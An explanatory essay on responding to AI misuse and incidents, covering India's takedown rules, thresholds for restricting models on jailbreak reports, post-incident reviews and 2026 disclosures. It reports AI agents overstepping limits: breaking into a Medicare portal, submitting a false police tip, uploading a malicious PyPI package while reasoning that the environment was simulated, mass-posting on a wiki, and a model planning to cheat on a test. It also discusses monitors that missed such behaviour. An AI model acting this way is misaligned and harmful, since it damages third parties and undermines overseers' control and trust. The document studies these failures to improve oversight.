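In February 2026, India's government cut the time for obeying a removal order from 36 hours to three. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months.

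The amendment that shortened the deadline also requires large platforms to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed on official orders, so one order now starts an automated search for copies (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi's automated takedown law*). Meta attributes the increase to this search, not to a rise in the number of orders, so the shorter deadline probably isn't the main cause. Many of the 5.44 million items may have been true copies of unlawful posts.

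Some of the blocks clearly look like mistakes. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party has sued Meta and the government over blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that featured the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. Meta later restored some of the posts. Sinha also describes restrictions on a political cartoonist's account and on a legal news site's videos about Supreme Court hearings. One possible explanation is that the system matched a photograph that had also appeared in a banned post. The people suing chose their examples, so the cases show that wrongful blocking happens but not how often. The court has adjourned the youth wing's case until 18 January.

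Users can't challenge a removal they don't know about. According to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), the rules don't require notice to affected users, but an Indian high court held in October that the authorities' removal orders must come with it.

Removing the wrong post can also put a company at legal risk if the post belongs to someone powerful. Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026) reports that Meta briefly took down a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and a parliamentary committee warned that the company could lose its legal protection for users' posts unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised. Meta also risks losing that protection if it fails to remove what the government orders it to. It has much more reason to hesitate before removing a prime minister's video than before removing a wedding invitation.

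A legal deadline for fixing jailbreaks would probably have similar effects. A regulator would easily notice a late repair but would struggle to count the harmless requests that a rushed classifier blocks. A deadline for starting an investigation or sending a first report would put less pressure on developers to block too much.

### Objections to acting first

Acting on reports before checking them gives power to whoever sends them. The formula treats *p* as fixed, but *p* will fall if people learn that they can take a competitor's feature offline just by reporting it. Suppose a developer receives 10 real reports and 10 false ones a month. If a rival or a prankster adds 90 more false ones, the share of real reports drops from 50% to about 9%, which is too low to justify switching off the feature even in the first example.

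Developers can test a reported jailbreak by running the prompt, but they can't so easily test a claim about who is using it or how much damage it could do. A competitor could send a real jailbreak and exaggerate its importance. Developers should therefore make their own estimate of *h* and give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate.

The harm to defenders is part of *c*, but it is easy to underestimate because it looks like ordinary inconvenience. In the first example, withdrawing the model costs harmless users $40,000 an hour. If some of them are security teams that use it to find flaws, losing it might let through attacks that do another $20,000 of damage. Withdrawal would then cost $60,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm, so the developer shouldn't withdraw the model however sure it is. An allowlist of verified security teams would reduce the loss.

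Frequent false alarms also wear staff out. If a certain kind of misuse occurs twice a year and the monitor gives one false alarm a day, staff will dismiss about 180 false alarms for each real one. By the earlier calculation, this monitor detects misuse about seven hours sooner than one that gives a false alarm a month. That advantage disappears if staff stop believing the alarms and leave a real one until morning.

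These objections are strong against withdrawing a model on an unverified report, but much weaker against a mild measure that the developer can quickly reverse. Truong and colleagues suggest that, in unclear cases, platforms show a post to fewer people while they assess it. An AI developer could limit how fast new accounts can send requests, or pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. If a rate limit costs harmless users $500 an hour and prevents a net $9,500 of harm, the threshold is 5%.

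The developer can then tighten the restrictions as the evidence improves. Suppose a report arrives from a stranger and staff put *p* at 8%. They apply the rate limit and try the jailbreak. An hour later they reproduce it, raise *p* to 60%, and switch off the feature. They would consider withdrawing the model only if the attacks continued without the feature. A false report would have cost harmless users $500, and the sender would have gained very little.

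Starting with mild measures has weaknesses. Attackers who notice a rate limit may hurry to finish before stricter measures follow, and those who need only one answer can ignore it. Mild restrictions also tend to outlast the reason for them, because each user loses too little to complain. One remedy is to make every emergency restriction expire after a fixed time, such as 48 hours, unless a named person renews it and records why.

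## Post-incident reviews, drills and the return to service

A post-incident review is a written account of what happened, why, and what the organisation will change. The person in charge should use it to establish what happened and whether the repair works before renewing or lifting an emergency restriction.

Some documents look like reviews but serve other purposes. In a public apology, a company accepts blame and tries to win back trust. In a compliance report, it gives an authority the information a law requires, often in confidence. In an outside investigation, someone other than the company chooses the questions. One document can serve several purposes. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for example, OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and explained when it found out and what it was changing.

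### What a useful review records

A review is most useful to the next team if it gives a date and time for each step:

- **First signal:** when the misuse began, and when the company first held evidence of it, even if nobody looked at that evidence.
- **Confirmation:** when staff established that the misuse was real, and how.
- **Containment:** what they restricted, and who approved it.
- **Notification:** whom they told, through which channel, and when the recipient read the message.
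- **Repair:** what they changed, and when the change reached every product.
- **Users wrongly affected:** how many harmless requests or accounts the response blocked, and for how long.
- **Retest:** whether the original misuse, and variations on it, now fail.

Companies have little reason to count the users they wrongly affected, who often don't know why a request failed. But without that count, nobody can estimate how much harm a false alarm does, and staff will have to guess again in the next incident.

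A review needs to cover more when the system is an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by itself with tools such as a web browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining the tools the agent could use, the reasoning it wrote down, and how the developer trained it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the computer unusable. In another, a model's written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on a test.

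### Detection and notification delays in 2026

Some of the most precisely dated incidents of 2026 involved agents that went beyond their instructions during a developer's own training and tests. The developers had to notice the problem, contain it and tell the people affected, so these cases test the same procedures as a misuse incident, even though nobody was misusing the models.

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending early on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September and said it had found no evidence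 that the agent had reached patients' records.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page asking for tips about an unsolved murder, the model submitted an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, because the website had marked it as spam.

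| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found out | by 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time to find out | up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from finding out to telling | at least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

Both companies took weeks to notice what their own agents had done, although the evidence was in their logs. Anthropic then told the police within nine days, while OpenAI waited at least 29 days to write to Services Australia. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now thought it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The EU code of practice avoids this problem by letting a developer leave the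 root cause out of its first report. On 6 October OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff opened the message nearly 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A phone call to a named official would probably have prevented most of the delay.

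The false tip did little harm, largely because of a spam filter. If the form had worked as intended, detectives might have spent ten weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

### Who writes the account

Reviewers differ in their access to evidence and in the findings they would prefer to avoid. A developer has the logs, the model and the staff to investigate an incident, but some findings could damage its reputation.

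Anthropic has published an unusually frank example. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. A partner had misconfigured the exercises, so models that had been told they had no internet access were online. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering records for an upcoming investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and with them a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

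In September Anthropic also changed its explanation. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from points in that transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. It generally kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

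Anthropic attributed its weak first analysis partly to its wish to disclose quickly. OpenAI made the opposite mistake with Medicare by waiting for a full account. Anthropic's mistake was easier to correct, since a company can revise an explanation later. Waiting lost a month in which a victim might have fixed the vulnerability.

An outside reviewer can catch errors that a company does not want to find. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

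Outsiders, however, may have their own mistakes to explain. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had designed the test, so both were involved in the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report on the institute's website. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

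Investigators without special access can uncover an incident that a company has kept quiet. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. According to Reuters, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI had treated the episode as a research finding, unlike the Hugging Face breach, which had harmed a third party's security. Only OpenAI had the records needed to explain the posts.

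Governments can demand records that companies would not volunteer. After the Buffalo attack, New York's governor asked the state's attorney general, Letitia James, to investigate the platforms the gunman had used. Her office's report of October 2022 covered the months before the attack, including how he was radicalised on the message board 4chan, where he saw a clip of the Christchurch video, and how he kept a private journal of his plans on Discord. GIFCT's debriefs are unlikely to cover that period in such detail because they concentrate on how companies handled an attack. James also used the report to call for new laws, including restrictions on livestreaming such as a broadcast delay, which Facebook had rejected after Christchurch. Her support for new laws gave her a reason to emphasise what the platforms did wrong, but the evidence her office collected is useful even to people who disagree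 with her proposals.

When a warning passes between two organisations, a complete review needs both sets of records. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could not have known from its own records when officials opened its email or how slowly the news spread within the Australian government. The rest of the timeline came from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November in response to a senator's request.

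### Deciding when to lift restrictions

A developer should lift a restriction once keeping it does more harm than it is likely to prevent. The formula for imposing restrictions also applies here, with *p* as the probability that the misuse would resume. In the earlier example of a coding model, switching off the feature that runs programs was worthwhile above 10%, so the developer should restore it once *p* falls below 10%. The threshold for withdrawing the whole model was 80%, so a withdrawn model should return much sooner than the feature, which should stay off while testing continues.

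The retest provides the main evidence for *p*. If testers make 300 varied attempts at the misuse and every one fails, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. If they make only 30 and all fail, the upper limit is about 10%. Both figures assume that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, so somebody who didn't design the repair should write some of them. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who automates a thousand attempts would succeed about ten times.

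The developer can restore access in stages, perhaps starting with verified customers, once the repair works on every access route without blocking too many harmless requests and staff have searched the logs for earlier misuse. Beforehand, it should decide what evidence would make it reimpose the restriction, and give that decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the product's revenue.

After the October disclosures, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The condition is sensible but would be easier to check if it included a numerical threshold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already listed a new classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

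Anthropic also replayed the three original break-ins against its monitors, which is the kind of retest a review should include. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three break-ins, and the classifiers that guard autonomous work in Claude Code would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. In a replica of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The behaviour is less common in the newer models but has not gone away, so a decision to restore internet access would depend largely on the monitors.

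### What a study of 9,705 incident entries found

Evidence that a response worked is much scarcer than evidence that someone announced one. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined 9,705 entries from three public AI incident databases, with one news article per entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 entries.

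The researchers found that many real responses didn't fit an existing Massachusetts Institute of Technology list of ways to reduce AI risk. They added four categories to it: corrections and restrictions; legal and regulatory action; financial and market measures; and avoidance and denial. Each entry could have several labels. The new categories accounted for 36.9% of labels in the AI Incident Database, 37.1% in a second collection, AIAAIC, and 41.9% in the OECD's monitor. Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries had at least one of the new labels.

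These shares combine companies that switched off a dangerous feature with companies that denied there was a problem, so they don't measure how often companies fixed anything. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a reported response may be only a promise, and that they did not check whether anyone carried it out or whether it reduced harm. Each entry also relies on a single article, which will miss any repair made after it was published.

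The researchers think denial delays the information that regulators, courts and the public need, and so can prolong the harm. OpenAI's silence about the wiki posts was not a denial, but it had a similar effect, because nobody outside the company could examine the behaviour until the Nightingale Collective found it.

### Drills and outside assessments

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and make the decisions it would require. There is little public evidence that these exercises speed up a real response. GIFCT's members practised activating their protocol four days before the Buffalo shooting and then used it, but nobody can tell how they would have done without the practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024 and drew on them for a guide to sharing information, published in January 2025. A guide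 is a useful product of an exercise, but it doesn't show that anyone would follow it during a real incident.

Drills are better at exposing specific gaps. One test message to Services Australia's inbox would have shown that a warning could wait there for a day and a half. A developer could give its duty staff a 90-minute ultimatum like the one Anthropic reportedly received over Fable 5, and see whether they can find someone authorized to answer it. Discussion alone won't reveal a broken off switch, so staff should sometimes restore an old version or disable a feature on a test copy of the real system, and time how long it takes.

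Outsiders have mostly assessed companies' written plans. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, cited earlier on escalation procedures, gave the 12 companies' safety frameworks a median score of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework combining the best practices already found in the group would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which would check whether staff had followed the plan.

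California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives published plans some force, but it may also encourage companies to write vague ones, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

Assessing how companies behave in practice depends on what they disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue connected with an assessment of AI companies in February and March 2026, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably has more to do with its willingness to publish than with any difference in how its models behave. The catalogue could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies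 had concealed or never noticed.

### Should companies publish their reviews?

The best argument for publishing is that other developers can use what they read. When Anthropic built new tests after its own break-ins, it included a scenario based on parts of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. It also released the full transcript of the PyPI attack so others could check its analysis. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old runs, and another company could review its own after reading about either case.

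A developer can patch its own model before publishing a review, so that the review doesn't teach attackers, but it can't repair someone else's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. That is reasonable, but it makes the company's statement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" hard to check. Developers could still publish the timeline straight away, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a company took 72 days to find a problem and nine more to report it.

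Legal exposure is a harder problem. Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from warning one another, and it also gives lawyers a reason to tell staff not to write down the warning signs they missed. OpenAI's spokesperson said its legal team had not discouraged an investigation of the wiki posts. Aviation offers a partial model, because US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of civil suits for damages. Similar protection could cover an AI review's analysis but not the underlying logs, so that victims could still prove their case.

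Companies can also use voluntary reviews to choose which failures the public hears about. On 16 September, less than two weeks after outsiders had exposed the wiki posts, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six cases from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws would not have covered such events. He wanted legislators to expand those laws.

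A legal duty to publish would make it harder to hide an incident, but a company could still meet it with a flattering account. Requiring the company to report the dates, the number of harmless users affected and the result of the retest would make that more difficult, especially if an auditor could check them against the logs. A small developer might struggle to report all this for every minor incident, so the duty would need a severity threshold. That threshold should count near misses, because otherwise it would have excluded a false murder tip that happened to land in a spam folder.
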